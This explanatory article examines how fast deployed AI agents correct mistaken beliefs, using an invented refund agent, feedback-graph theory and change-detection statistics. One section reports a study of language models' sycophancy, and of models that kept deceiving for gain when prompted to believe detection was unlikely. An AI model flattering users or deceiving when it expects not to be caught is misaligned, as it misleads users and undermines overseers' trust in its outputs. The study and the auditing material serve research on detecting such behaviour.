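# Feedback bandwidth and how quickly deployed agents correct mistaken models

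## What determines how long a mistaken belief lasts

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, editing files or issuing payments, and using the results to choose its next action. Most agents now run on a large language model. All agents act on beliefs about their surroundings, such as that customers have 30 days to return a purchase or that a database column holds prices in dollars. A belief here is anything in the agent's trained parameters or stored text that leads it to act as though something were true. A mistaken model is a false belief about how the environment works that affects what the agent does. An agent may have a mistaken model when it is deployed, or a true belief may become false later when the environment changes.

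The correction time of a mistaken model runs from the moment the belief becomes false until the agent's behaviour no longer depends on it. How long that takes depends heavily on feedback bandwidth, which is the information about the truth of its beliefs that the agent receives per unit of time:

$$\text{feedback bandwidth} = \text{information per observation} \times \text{observations per unit of time}$$

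"Feedback bandwidth" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term, but similar concepts exist. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) compares a learning agent with a communication channel, whose designers try to maximise throughput in bits per second. The paper adds that an agent needs bits only as a means to reward, so some bits are worth far more to it than others. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expresses training efficiency as samples per unit of computation times bits per sample. Feedback bandwidth is the same product with time in place of computation. For an agent deployed in a real environment, time is usually the better denominator, because buying more computing power doesn't make data arrive faster.

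How often feedback arrives and how clear it is can change in opposite directions. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that most interactions are short and that users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect longer tasks to make responses rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete outcome rather than a single edit. Whether bandwidth then rises or falls depends on which factor changes more.

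### The refund agent

This section uses an invented example throughout. A retailer's agent decides 200 refund requests a day and gets 2% of them wrong, or four a day, for various reasons. The retailer then extends its return window for clothing from 30 days to 60 and shortens the one for electronics from 30 days to 14. Nobody tells the agent, so it keeps applying 30 days to both, and its error rate rises to 6%, or twelve wrong decisions a day.

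Customers complain about the new wrongful refusals but not the new wrongful approvals. A customer who is refused a return on a jacket after 45 days finds the new policy on the retailer's website and complains. A customer who gets a refund for headphones after 20 days has no reason to write, so the wrongful approval looks exactly like a correct one in the agent's records.

### Observations and rewards

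An agent works in a loop in which it observes, decides, acts and observes the result. In the notation of Lu and colleagues, the agent takes an action $A_t$ at time $t$ and the environment returns an observation $O_{t+1}$, which joins the history on which the next action depends. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in more detail for language-model agents. The agent has only a partial view of the environment's true state, so it maintains a "belief state", which it updates after each action using the previous belief state, its memory, the action, the new observation and a reward. A mistaken model is an error in the belief state that no update has yet removed.

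An observation is whatever the agent gets back, such as the text of a complaint, an error message or a database record. A reward is a number that scores how good the outcome was. Lin and colleagues treat the reward as a separate output of the environment, while Lu and colleagues compute it from the history, the action and the observation. By the data-processing inequality, a reward computed this way cannot contain more information about the environment than the data it was computed from, and a single number usually contains much less. Suppose a customer writes that the agent refused to take back a jacket bought 45 days ago, although the website promises 60 days. Anyone who reads the message can tell that the agent is wrong about the return window. If the retailer's software turns the message into a score of −1, the agent can learn only that one decision displeased someone.

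Such compression is common in training. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of research agents that run for 5 to 30 minutes per task and produce tool calls, intermediate reasoning and error traces. The training procedure reduces all of this to one number. A deployed agent can avoid this loss if its operator passes the observations on to it. A good score is also weak evidence that an agent's beliefs are true. If the retailer rates its agent by customer satisfaction, the wrongful approvals will improve the rating.

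### Bits, nats, KL divergence and regret

An event of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, so the result of a fair coin toss carries $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Using the natural logarithm instead gives the information in nats, and one bit equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

To correct a mistaken model the agent needs information that tells the truth apart from what it believes. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures this. It is the average evidence that one observation gives for the true account of the data over a false one. Suppose an auditor checks the refund agent's decisions one at a time and marks each right or wrong. The true error rate is 6%, and the false account is that it still stands at 2%. A "wrong" verdict is three times as probable on the true account, which makes it worth $\ln(0.06/0.02) \approx 1.10$ nats in favour of the truth. A "right" verdict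 is slightly less probable on the true account and counts against it by about 0.042 nats. Weighting the two by how often they really occur gives

$$0.06 \ln\frac{0.06}{0.02} + 0.94 \ln\frac{0.94}{0.98} \approx 0.027 \text{ nats} \approx 0.039 \text{ bits.}$$

The figure is small because 94 of every 100 verdicts are "right", which the false account also predicts. An auditor who checked all 200 decisions every day would supply about 5.3 nats a day, which is the feedback bandwidth of this channel for this belief. Checking half the decisions would halve the bandwidth.

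KL divergence depends on the order of the two accounts. If the error rate is really 2% and the false account puts it at 6%, each verdict yields only 0.019 nats, so after a repair it takes more verdicts to establish that the error rate has fallen than it took to establish that it had risen. The divergence is zero when both accounts predict the same observations. If the refund agent receives only complaints, more of them won't help it detect wrongful approvals, because neither wrongful nor correct approvals lead to complaints.

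Regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best fixed action, measures the loss from slow correction. If each correct refund decision scores one point and the best fixed action is to apply the new policy with the usual 2% of slips, the agent loses $200 \times (0.06 - 0.02) = 8$ points a day. Lu and colleagues define regret more generally, against the best possible policy, and note that regret per step falls as an agent learns. The refund agent's daily regret stays at 8 points until someone or something corrects the agent, so its total regret is 8 points times the correction time in days.

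### Where a correction can live

In most deployed agents, the language model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, stay fixed after training. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of repeated updates, and concludes that anything the agent learns afterwards must reach it through its input. A correction can therefore be held in the current context, in external memory, or, if someone retrains the model, in new weights.

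The context is the text that the model has in front of it while it works. Adding the line "clothing now has a 60-day window" takes effect on the next request, but the line lasts only as long as the context does and takes up some of its limited room. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) measured how much context alone can improve an agent's performance. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, a stream of 109 tasks in four environments, among them a code repository and a database, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. Replaying earlier attempts and their outcomes in the context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised it to 51.6%. Agents with earlier attempts in their context looked things up less often, which saved effort, but they also frequently skipped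 inspecting and verifying the task at hand. This is a hazard for the refund agent, because a context full of old cases decided on a 30-day window makes the model less likely to open the policy page.

An agent can keep a correction after a conversation ends by storing it in memory outside the model and retrieving it when needed. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this on simulated customer-service conversations at a bank, using the memory system of The Memory Company, where all three work. After each conversation the agent wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that", and it could search its rules in later conversations. When the agent was also shown the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the model Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often as it did without memory, even though the version without memory could search the same 700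 or so policy documents. The feedback was always accurate and the same 97 tasks appeared four times, so the result is mainly evidence that a stored correction can hold when a known situation recurs. It is weaker evidence about new situations or rules that have since gone out of date.

A correction in memory also has no effect until the agent retrieves it. In the bank experiment, the agent saw remembered rules only when it chose to search its memory. The opposite design puts the whole memory into the context for every query, but *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes how the model then has to process a larger and more mixed body of text as the memory grows.

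New weights persist without taking up context, but they are slow and expensive to produce. Tablan and colleagues note that updating weights requires training infrastructure, risks losing abilities the model had, and calls for new evaluation and safety checks every time. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) considers it promising to move as much long-term adaptation as possible into external memory and tools, and to reserve weight updates for where they work best. Deployed agents usually have fixed weights, but Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor produces a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, including the time for regression tests. Each cycle uses billions of tokens of user interaction, because the training signal is noisy and needs large batches. A retailer with 200 refund requests a day has too little data for this, so correcting its agent will almost always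 mean changing an instruction or a memory entry.

### Five parts of correction time

Correction time divides into five waits:

$$T = T_{\text{test}} + T_{\text{result}} + T_{\text{evidence}} + T_{\text{uptake}} + T_{\text{repair}}$$

This sum only divides up the time a mistaken belief lasts, and other divisions would be equally correct. It can't be used to predict anything until someone fills in the terms. An operator can use it to see how much of the time each term accounts for.

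A false belief does no harm and produces no evidence of the error until the agent takes an action whose consequences depend on it. The refund agent could be wrong about returns of musical instruments for a year if nobody returned one. After that action, the agent has to wait for the first result that could reveal the error. If it wrongly refused a refund, the wait lasts until the customer complains, but a wrongful approval goes undetected unless somebody audits the decision.

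A single count or score is rarely enough to show that a belief is wrong. With an unchanged error rate of 2%, chance alone produces seven or more wrong decisions on about one day in nine, so one bad day is weak evidence and gathering enough takes longer. A detailed complaint that quotes the new policy can shorten this wait to almost nothing. Uptake is when the agent changes its belief and behaviour in response to the evidence, though agents sometimes read contrary evidence and carry on as before. Repair means saving the correction where it will last and dealing with whatever the agent had already built on the old belief.

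In practice the waits overlap, and some repeat. If a repair fails, for example, the evidence has to build up again. An operator can also bypass most of the waits. If someone had added the new return policy to the agent's instructions on the morning of the change, no one would have had to wait for a test, a complaint or a pattern of complaints.

### Why a faster model does not shorten the wait

The table lists invented but plausible durations for the refund agent, then repeats them for a model that runs ten times faster. With the eight extra mistakes a day spread evenly over 24 hours, the first test of the belief comes about three hours after the change.

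| Part of correction time | Refund agent | With a model ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Until an action tests the belief | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Until the first complaint arrives | 5 days | 5 days |
| Until there is enough evidence | 2 days | 2 days |
| Uptake | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Repair, including a manager's approval | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 8 days, 3 hours, 10 minutes | 8 days, 3 hours, 1 minute |

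The faster model saves nine minutes out of more than eight days, and the agent makes about 65 extra wrong decisions with either model. Customers determine how quickly requests and complaints arrive, and a manager determines how quickly approval comes. Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists the speed of the outside world among the factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, because agents have to interact with the world to learn. Amodei says extra intelligence may not be able to speed up some things, including anything that involves communicating with people.

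Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around such limits over time. A more capable model, unlike one that is merely faster, could do this by learning more from each observation or by seeking out different ones. For example, a more capable refund agent might save days by inferring the new policy from a single complaint where another agent would need ten, or by checking the policy page every morning so that it never needs a complaint.

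Speed helps when the agent sets its own pace. A coding agent that runs its tests after every edit will test a false belief about the code sooner if it edits faster. But if the tests take an hour, a faster agent also makes more edits based on that belief before the first result comes back.

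## Finding the mistakes that the agent's feedback cannot reveal

The five waits describe cases where evidence against a mistaken model eventually arrives. For some beliefs it never does, so the correction time has no upper limit. An operator can find many of these beliefs in advance by listing the agent's important beliefs and checking which actions would produce evidence against each one and whether the agent still takes those actions. For the refund agent, the list might begin like this.

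| Belief | Action that would produce contrary evidence | Does the agent still take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing can come back for 30 days | Refusing a jacket after day 30 | Yes, every day |
| Electronics can come back for 30 days | Refusing headphones between day 15 and day 30 | No, it approves them |
| Musical instruments can come back for 30 days | Deciding a request about an instrument | Perhaps once a year |
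| Customers who report damage are truthful | Inspecting the returned item | No, the warehouse does this and doesn't report back |

The mistaken belief about electronics is the costly one. Suppose half of the eight extra mistakes a day are wrongful approvals. The eight-day correction time in the earlier table holds only if whoever handles the first jacket complaint reads the whole new policy. If that person changes only the clothing window, the complaints stop but the agent keeps making four wrongful approvals a day, or 1,460 a year.

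### Feedback graphs

Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, give a precise way to describe what an agent's actions reveal. Draw a dot for each action, and draw an arrow from action $i$ to action $j$ if taking $i$ shows the agent what $j$ would have cost. An arrow from an action to itself means that the agent sees the cost of what it did. Four standard cases are:

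- Full feedback, with arrows from every action to every action. An investor who puts everything into one stock each day still sees how all the others did.
- Bandit feedback, where each action has only an arrow to itself. A website that shows a visitor one advertisement learns whether the visitor clicked on that one.
- Apple tasting, where a packer either tastes an apple and discards it or ships it untasted. Tasting reveals what both choices would have cost, and shipping reveals nothing.
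- The revealing action, where one action always costs a full point but shows the cost of everything, and no other action shows anything.

Apple tasting problems are common in practice. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, give the example of a card company that must investigate a payment to find out at once whether it was fraudulent. The refund agent is in the same position. If every wrongly refused customer complained, the agent could tell from a refusal whether it should have refused or approved, but it cannot tell this from an approval.

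Alon and colleagues sort all such graphs into three classes by the regret of the best possible learner in the worst environment, over $T$ decisions that each incur a loss between 0 and 1. The figures below omit logarithmic and graph-dependent factors.

| Class | What the agent can see | Order of regret | For $T = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly observable | Each action's cost shows when the agent takes that action, or when it takes any other | $T^{1/2}$ | 100 |
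| Weakly observable | Each action's cost shows somewhere, but at least one fails the stronger test | $T^{2/3}$ | 464 |
| Unobservable | At least one action's cost never shows | $T$ | 10,000 |

The refund agent makes 10,000 decisions in 50 days. In the unobservable class, the environment can set the hidden cost to 0 or 1 throughout, and the agent cannot tell which.

The difference between 100 and 464 comes from how many points the agent loses while gathering information. Suppose the best action beats its rival by $\varepsilon$ points per decision. Telling them apart takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations, and an agent that never does so loses $\varepsilon T$ points. In a weakly observable problem, the agent may have to take a bad action to get each observation, losing about one point each time, so it loses about $1/\varepsilon^2$ points while learning. The worst case is $\varepsilon =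 T^{-1/3}$, where the agent loses $T^{2/3}$ points whether or not it learns. A bandit learner learns by trying the two close actions and loses only $\varepsilon$ when it picks the wrong one. It therefore loses about $1/\varepsilon$ points while learning, and the same reasoning gives a worst-case loss of $T^{1/2}$. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) draws the same distinction for a broader family of problems.

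A small change in a deployment can move it from one class to another. If the refund agent can also refer a request to a supervisor, who always decides correctly and tells the agent the answer, the problem is strongly observable, because refusals and referrals both show whether approving would have been right. If the retailer then replaces its complaints address with a web form that nobody reads, the arrows from refusing to itself and to approving disappear. Only referrals now reveal anything, so the problem is weakly observable and the order of regret over 50 days rises from 100 to 464. If the supervisor also leaves, the problem becomes unobservable.

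Alon and colleagues show that removing at most two arrows can make any strongly observable graph with at least three actions weakly observable (a graph with two actions can't be weakly observable). Sometimes removing one arrow is enough. In a bandit problem with an added revealing action, hiding the result of a single ordinary action raises the regret to order $T^{2/3}$. But an agent doesn't always need to see its own results. A police officer who gets a daily report of crimes everywhere else, but can't know what their own presence prevented, learns about as fast as with full feedback.

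These rates describe the best possible learner, which deliberately tries actions it doesn't currently favour. Apple tasting is strongly observable, but an agent that approves every 20-day-old pair of headphones never takes the action that would give it feedback. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$, as it would if the problem were unobservable.

### Partial monitoring

In feedback graphs, whenever the agent sees a loss, it sees the exact figure. Partial monitoring is a more general framework in which one table gives the loss of each action under each outcome and another gives the signal that the agent receives. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) proves a full classification of these problems by how regret grows with the number of rounds, $T$. Regret is zero if one action is best whatever happens, and otherwise it grows as $T^{1/2}$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$.

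*Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to services that answer some questions with a cheap language model and send others to an expensive one. This is apple tasting again, because serving the cheap answer never reveals whether it was wrong. Suppose the expensive model costs 1 per question and a wrong answer loses the service 10. A router that estimates the cheap model's error rate at 5% calculates an expected loss of 0.5 per question, so it never calls the expensive model. If the error rate on some topic is actually 20%, the service loses an average of 2 per question there, twice the price of the expensive model, and nothing in the router's records looks unusual.

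Balagopalan and colleagues also note that the growth rates still hold when the learner first sees a description of each case, as the refund agent does. For their own algorithms, however, they assume that one of the models the learner considers is correct.

### When every model the agent considers is wrong

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, drop that assumption. Their agent has a set of possible models of its environment, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts on the result, but the set may not contain the truth. For a single agent, the misfit of model $\theta$ is

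$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{Q(Y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(Y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the share of the time that the agent takes action $x$, $Q$ is the true distribution of results $Y$, and $Q_\theta$ is the distribution under the model. This is KL divergence averaged over the agent's own actions, so a model pays no penalty for being wrong about actions the agent never takes. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium the agent does what is best according to its belief, and its belief includes only models with the smallest misfit given what it does. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

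This can go wrong in a version of the refund agent whose memory has one entry for "the return window", which can be 14, 30 or 60 days. The true window is 60 days for clothing and 14 for electronics, which a single entry can't represent. Suppose that clothing makes up 80% of the requests between day 31 and day 60, and that customers always complain about wrong refusals and never about correct ones. The agent allows for a 10% rate of exceptions to whichever rule it considers.

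While it applies 30 days, it refuses all of these requests and 80% of the customers complain. The 60-day rule gives each complaint a probability of 0.9, and the 30-day rule gives it 0.1. The misfit per refusal is therefore

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.04 \text{ nats}$$

for 60 days, against 1.36 nats for 30. The agent switches to 60 days for everything. From then on it refuses only requests made after day 60, nobody complains, and no new observation counts against the rule. It also starts to approve headphones on day 45, which it used to refuse correctly. Of the three possible entries only 60 is stable, because applying 14 or 30 leads to complaints that favour 60. An operator who watched only the complaints would think that the agent had corrected itself.

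An agent may consider the truth but never take an action that would distinguish it from what the agent believes. From outside, this self-confirming belief can look the same as the belief of an agent that cannot represent the truth. For example, an agent with a separate memory entry for each product category could represent a 14-day return window for electronics. It keeps believing the window is 30 days because it never refuses a return of headphones on day 20 and nobody checks its approvals. Esponda and Pouzo show that when the truth is among the agent's possible models, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming.

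The two agents need different remedies. A single verdict from a supervisor on a pair of headphones can correct the agent with separate entries. The agent with a single entry can only treat that verdict as an exception or shorten the return window for jackets too, so someone has to change what its memory can represent.

More data doesn't help in the second case. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor who sees every result, criticises below-average performances and praises the others. A student's successive performances are independent, and neither criticism nor praise affects them, but the instructor assumes that without feedback each performance would repeat the last. Bad performances are usually followed by better ones and good ones by worse, so the best-fitting belief is that criticism raises the next performance by about 0.8 standard deviations and praise lowers it by as much.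 The instructor then starts criticising some above-average performances too. If the threshold for praise rises to one standard deviation above average, criticism still seems to raise the next performance by 0.29 standard deviations and praise to lower it by 1.53, so the instructor still believes that criticism helps and praise hurts.

An agent's actions can also change its situation as well as its data. In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2016), Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who doesn't realise that layoffs are more common when jobs are scarce. The worker searches mostly in bad times, becomes too pessimistic about finding work, and accepts wages that are too low. Keeping whichever agent performs best won't always remove such errors either. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) shows that when payoffs depend on what others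 do, agents who learn within a wrong set of models can outperform agents whose set includes the true model.

### "Epistemic Traps" and language models

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this theory to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Their agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them. Agreement earns a reward with probability $p_S$ and honesty with probability $p_H$, but the agent has a single number, $\theta$, for both. It believes that agreement earns a reward with probability $\theta$ and honesty with probability $1-\theta$. If it agrees in a share $\pi$ of cases, the best-fitting value is

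$$\theta^* = \pi p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H),$$

and it prefers to agree whenever $\theta^*$ is above 0.5.

Suppose agreement earns a reward with probability $p_S = 0.6$ and honesty with probability $p_H = 0.8$, so honesty is the better policy. An agent that always agrees arrives at $\theta^* = 0.6$, infers that honesty would earn a reward only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest arrives at $\theta^* = 0.2$ and stays honest. If an agent agrees more than 75% of the time, $\theta^*$ is above 0.5 and the agent still favors agreement. At 90% agreement, for example, $\theta^* = 0.56$, even though the agent's honest answers earn a reward 80% of the time.

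Xu and colleagues derive that honesty is the only lasting behaviour when $p_H > 0.5 > p_S$. If both probabilities are above 0.5, either honesty or agreement can persist, and if both are below 0.5, the agent alternates between them. The same derivation applies to hallucination if we replace agreement with a fluent falsehood. An agent that knew both probabilities would be honest whenever $p_H > p_S$.

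This result depends on the assumption that the two believed probabilities add up to one, and the 0.5 thresholds follow from it. Xu and colleagues offer the assumption as a representative simplification and don't derive it from how any language model works. Their comparison also gives the other agent two advantages at once, since it has a separate number for each action and already knows both. An agent that had separate numbers but had never tried honesty could still be stuck with a self-confirming belief.

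They tested the predictions on six models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-5 Nano. For each of 100 combinations of $p_S$ and $p_H$, each model made 50 choices in a row, seeing its last ten choices and rewards each time. As predicted, sycophancy was rare where the theory makes honesty the only outcome, results varied widely where both rewards were likely, and the models switched most often where both were unlikely. But a model that simply repeated rewarded choices and switched after failures could produce a similar pattern, so the experiment is weak evidence that the models hold a one-number belief.

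In a further analysis, an agent can deceive for a large gain but risks being caught. The experiment's payoffs are 100 for undetected deception, −100 for detected deception and 10 for honesty, so deception has a higher expected payoff than honesty only if the chance of detection is below 45%. If the agent can imagine only risks below 45%, it deceives whatever happens. If it can imagine risks on both sides of 45%, it can stay honest, but while honest it never tests the risk and could as easily hold an optimistic belief about it. Xu and colleagues call this "brittle alignment".

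In the experiment, the researchers set these ranges through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. Models with an overconfident prompt kept deceiving almost every time, even when detection was certain. Because the researchers wrote the beliefs into the prompt, this can't show that language models form such beliefs in training. The result still matters to operators, because a model may keep acting on a false statement in its system prompt despite direct evidence against it.

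### What deliberate testing costs and buys

The refund agent could test its belief about electronics by randomly refusing some requests that it would normally approve. If it refused ten a day, it would wrong nearly ten customers a day and would catch a request that should have been refused only once every few days. Even then, its only evidence would be that the customer didn't complain.

Referring requests to the supervisor is better, because the supervisor answers explicitly and no customer suffers. For weakly observable problems, Alon and colleagues' algorithm takes revealing actions in a share $(\delta \ln K / T)^{1/3}$ of decisions, where $K$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ is the number of revealing actions needed to reveal everything that is otherwise hard to see. With $K = 3$, $\delta = 1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the share is 4.8%, or about ten requests a day. This share is only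 a starting point, because the formula comes from a worst-case analysis and does not include what a mistake costs this retailer.

If four in every 200 requests are wrongly approved, a random referral has a one-in-50 chance of being one of them. Ten referrals a day would find one after five days on average, by which time the agent would have made about 20 wrongful approvals. At five minutes each, the referrals take about 300 hours of the supervisor's time a year, most of it spent confirming that nothing has changed. If one such change happens a year and would otherwise go unnoticed all year, the referrals prevent about 1,400 wrongful refunds. They are worthwhile if a wrongful refund costs the retailer more than about 13 minutes of the supervisor's time.

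Checking each return window in the agent's memory against the published policy every morning would take a few minutes and catch the change within a day, after about four wrongful approvals. This check works only for beliefs that someone has listed and that have a written source. Random referrals can also expose a belief that nobody thought to list, such as the agent's trust in reports of damage, if the supervisor has the warehouse's inspection results.

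## Estimating how many observations it takes to notice a mistake

The number of checks an auditor needs to tell that the refund agent's error rate is 6% and not 2% depends partly on whether the agent was wrong from the start or became wrong later. Statisticians treat the first case as a sequential testing problem and the second as a change detection problem.

### Beliefs that were wrong from the start

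Suppose the retailer deployed the agent believing its error rate was 2%, but it was 6% from the first day. As before, each "wrong" verdict from the auditor counts 1.10 nats towards 6%, and each "right" verdict counts 0.042 nats against it. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, adds up these scores, which are called log-likelihood ratios. It stops when the total reaches an upper limit, in favour of 6%, or a lower limit, in favour of 2%.

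For a 1% risk of error in each direction, the limits are about 4.6 and −4.6. If the true rate is 6%, the total rises by an average of 0.0267 nats per check and the test ends after about 168 checks, which is less than a day's decisions. If the true rate is 2%, the total falls by an average of 0.0189 nats per check and the test ends after about 239. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries* that when observations are independent, no test with the same error risks needs fewer on average, whichever rate is true. An auditor who fixed the number of checks in advance would need nearly 500.

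An agent that is confident in its false belief needs more evidence. By Bayes' rule, the log odds after the checks equal the log odds before them plus the total score. An agent that gives the truth one chance in 1,000 therefore starts $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats behind and needs about 258 checks to reach even odds. If it gives the truth one chance in a million, it needs about 517, only twice as many. But if it gives the truth no chance, like the refund agent whose memory had a single entry for all return windows, no number of checks is enough.

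### CUSUM

A running total works badly when a true belief becomes false. After 100 days at a 2% error rate, with every decision checked, the total is about −377 nats. If the error rate then rises to 6%, it takes another 14,000 checks, or 70 days, just to bring the total back to zero.

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it as follows:

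1. Start with a score of $W_0 = 0$.
2. After each observation $X_n$, add its log-likelihood ratio $\ell(X_n)$.
3. If the result is negative, set the score to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $b$.

The first three steps amount to

$$W_n = \max\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)\}.$$

In the refund example, about 26 right verdicts cancel one wrong verdict. At a 2% error rate, wrong verdicts come about 50 checks apart, so the score usually returns to zero between them. At 6%, they come about 17 checks apart, so the score tends to climb.

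The choice of threshold is a compromise between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. Xie and colleagues show a simulated data stream whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have given a false alarm at observation 112.

### Lorden's bound

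In 1971 Gary Lorden found how short the delay can be for a given false-alarm interval, the average number of observations between alarms when nothing is wrong. If the interval is $\gamma$ and each observation after the change gives an average of $D$ nats of evidence for it (the KL divergence), then the best possible worst-case delay is about

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}.$$

"Worst-case" means that the history before the change is as unhelpful as possible. For CUSUM, this happens when the score is zero at the moment of the change.

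The logarithm arises because chance rarely produces strong evidence. While nothing is wrong, the probability that the verdicts from a given check onwards will ever favour a change by $b$ nats is at most $e^{-b}$. False alarms therefore come at least $e^b$ checks apart on average, so a threshold of $b = \ln\gamma$ keeps the average interval at or above $\gamma$ checks. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives the same guarantee. After a change, the score rises by about $D$ per check and reaches the threshold after about $\ln\gamma / D$ checks. Lorden proved that no rule can improve on this in the limit of very long false-alarm intervals. Roughly, a faster rule would have to act on weaker evidence, which would cause too many false alarms.

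For the refund agent, $D$ is 0.0267 nats per checked decision. With a false-alarm interval of 10,000 decisions, or 50 days, the delay is

$$\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{0.0267} \approx 344 \text{ decisions},$$

or 1.7 days if an auditor checks every decision promptly. Doubling the false-alarm interval would add only 26 decisions. The size of the change matters much more, as the table shows for the same interval.

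| Error rate after the change | Nats per check | Checks needed | Days, at 200 checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0267 | 344 | 1.7 |
| 4% | 0.0079 | 1,161 | 5.8 |
| 3% | 0.0022 | 4,158 | 21 |
| 2.5% | 0.0006 | 15,575 | 78 |

When an error rate $p$ rises slightly, the KL divergence is approximately the square of the rise divided by $2p(1-p)$. Halving a small rise therefore roughly quadruples the delay in noticing it.

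The last row also shows a limit of the formula, because a delay of 15,575 checks is longer than the false-alarm interval itself. Lorden's result is accurate only when the interval is very long, and it overstates the delay when errors are rare. The score leaves zero only after a wrong verdict, and at a 2% error rate it takes about 108 checks to wait at zero, rise and fall back. A false alarm therefore has only about 93 chances to start in 10,000 checks, but the formula sets the threshold as though every check were a chance. A threshold of about 4.9 is enough instead of 9.2, and with it CUSUM detects the rise to 6% after about 160 checks. An operator can treat the formula's 344 as a quick, cautious estimate and set the threshold by simulation.

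A cruder rule, the Shewhart chart, also works well here. It uses only the latest batch of data. If the operator investigates whenever the auditor finds nine or more wrong decisions in a day, false alarms occur about once every 50 days, and the rule detects a rise to 6% after 1.2 days on average. Xie and colleagues note that ignoring earlier observations reduces performance, and that CUSUM's advantage is greatest when the change is small.

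### Checking only some of the decisions

Few operators can check every decision. If the auditor checks ten randomly chosen decisions a day and the operator still accepts one false alarm every 50 days, the false-alarm interval is 500 checks. The formula gives $\ln 500 / 0.0267 \approx 232$ checks, or 23 days. Cutting the checks by a factor of 20 makes the delay only about 13.5 times as long, because the alarm threshold can be lower when there are fewer checks in 50 days.

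The formula's estimate is even more conservative at this interval. An operator who raised the alarm at every tenth wrong verdict would also get a false alarm every 500 checks and would notice a 6% error rate after 167 checks. CUSUM with a threshold of about 2.1 would need a little over 60 checks, or about six days. So 23 days includes a wide margin if the verdicts are independent.

The auditor can do better by choosing when to check. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, modify CUSUM so that the score can fall below zero. While it is negative, the observer skips observations and the score rises by a fixed amount for each one skipped, so the pause is longer when the evidence for a change is weaker. They prove that, for a given share of observations skipped, this adds at most a constant to the detection delay, however long the interval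 between false alarms. In their simulations, using half of the observations before the change added little to the delay, while using a quarter added about six observations. Skipping at random did considerably worse. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) extends the method to changes of unknown size.

For the refund agent, the auditor could skip 20 decisions each time they find one correct while the score is at zero, then check every decision after finding a wrong one until the score returns to zero. This averages about 20 checks a day while the error rate is 2%. With a false alarm every 50 days, this schedule catches the rise to 6% in a little under three days, compared with just over four for a steady 20 checks a day. But the auditor must be free to check all 200 decisions on some days.

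Most of those three days go on waiting for the first wrong verdict. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that some waiting is unavoidable if the observer decides when to check only from earlier verdicts. If the observer can check a share $s$ of cases while all is well, the worst-case delay is at least about

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D} + \frac{1}{s}$$

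cases, where $D$ now measures how far the new error rate is from the highest acceptable one. The second term is the wait for the next check. It is only 20 decisions for an auditor who checks one in 20, but it dominates when checks are very rare.

An observer can avoid this wait by watching the cases, which take no extra effort to see. After the return policy changes, customers who have read it will send more requests about jackets bought over 30 days ago. That increase is a good reason to start checking for errors, though it isn't evidence of one. Cao tested the idea on models trained to predict incomes and travel times from Californian census data and then applied to other states. Where a model's errors had risen, even the best of three methods that used only past verdicts took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to notice as one that started checking when the inputs shifted.

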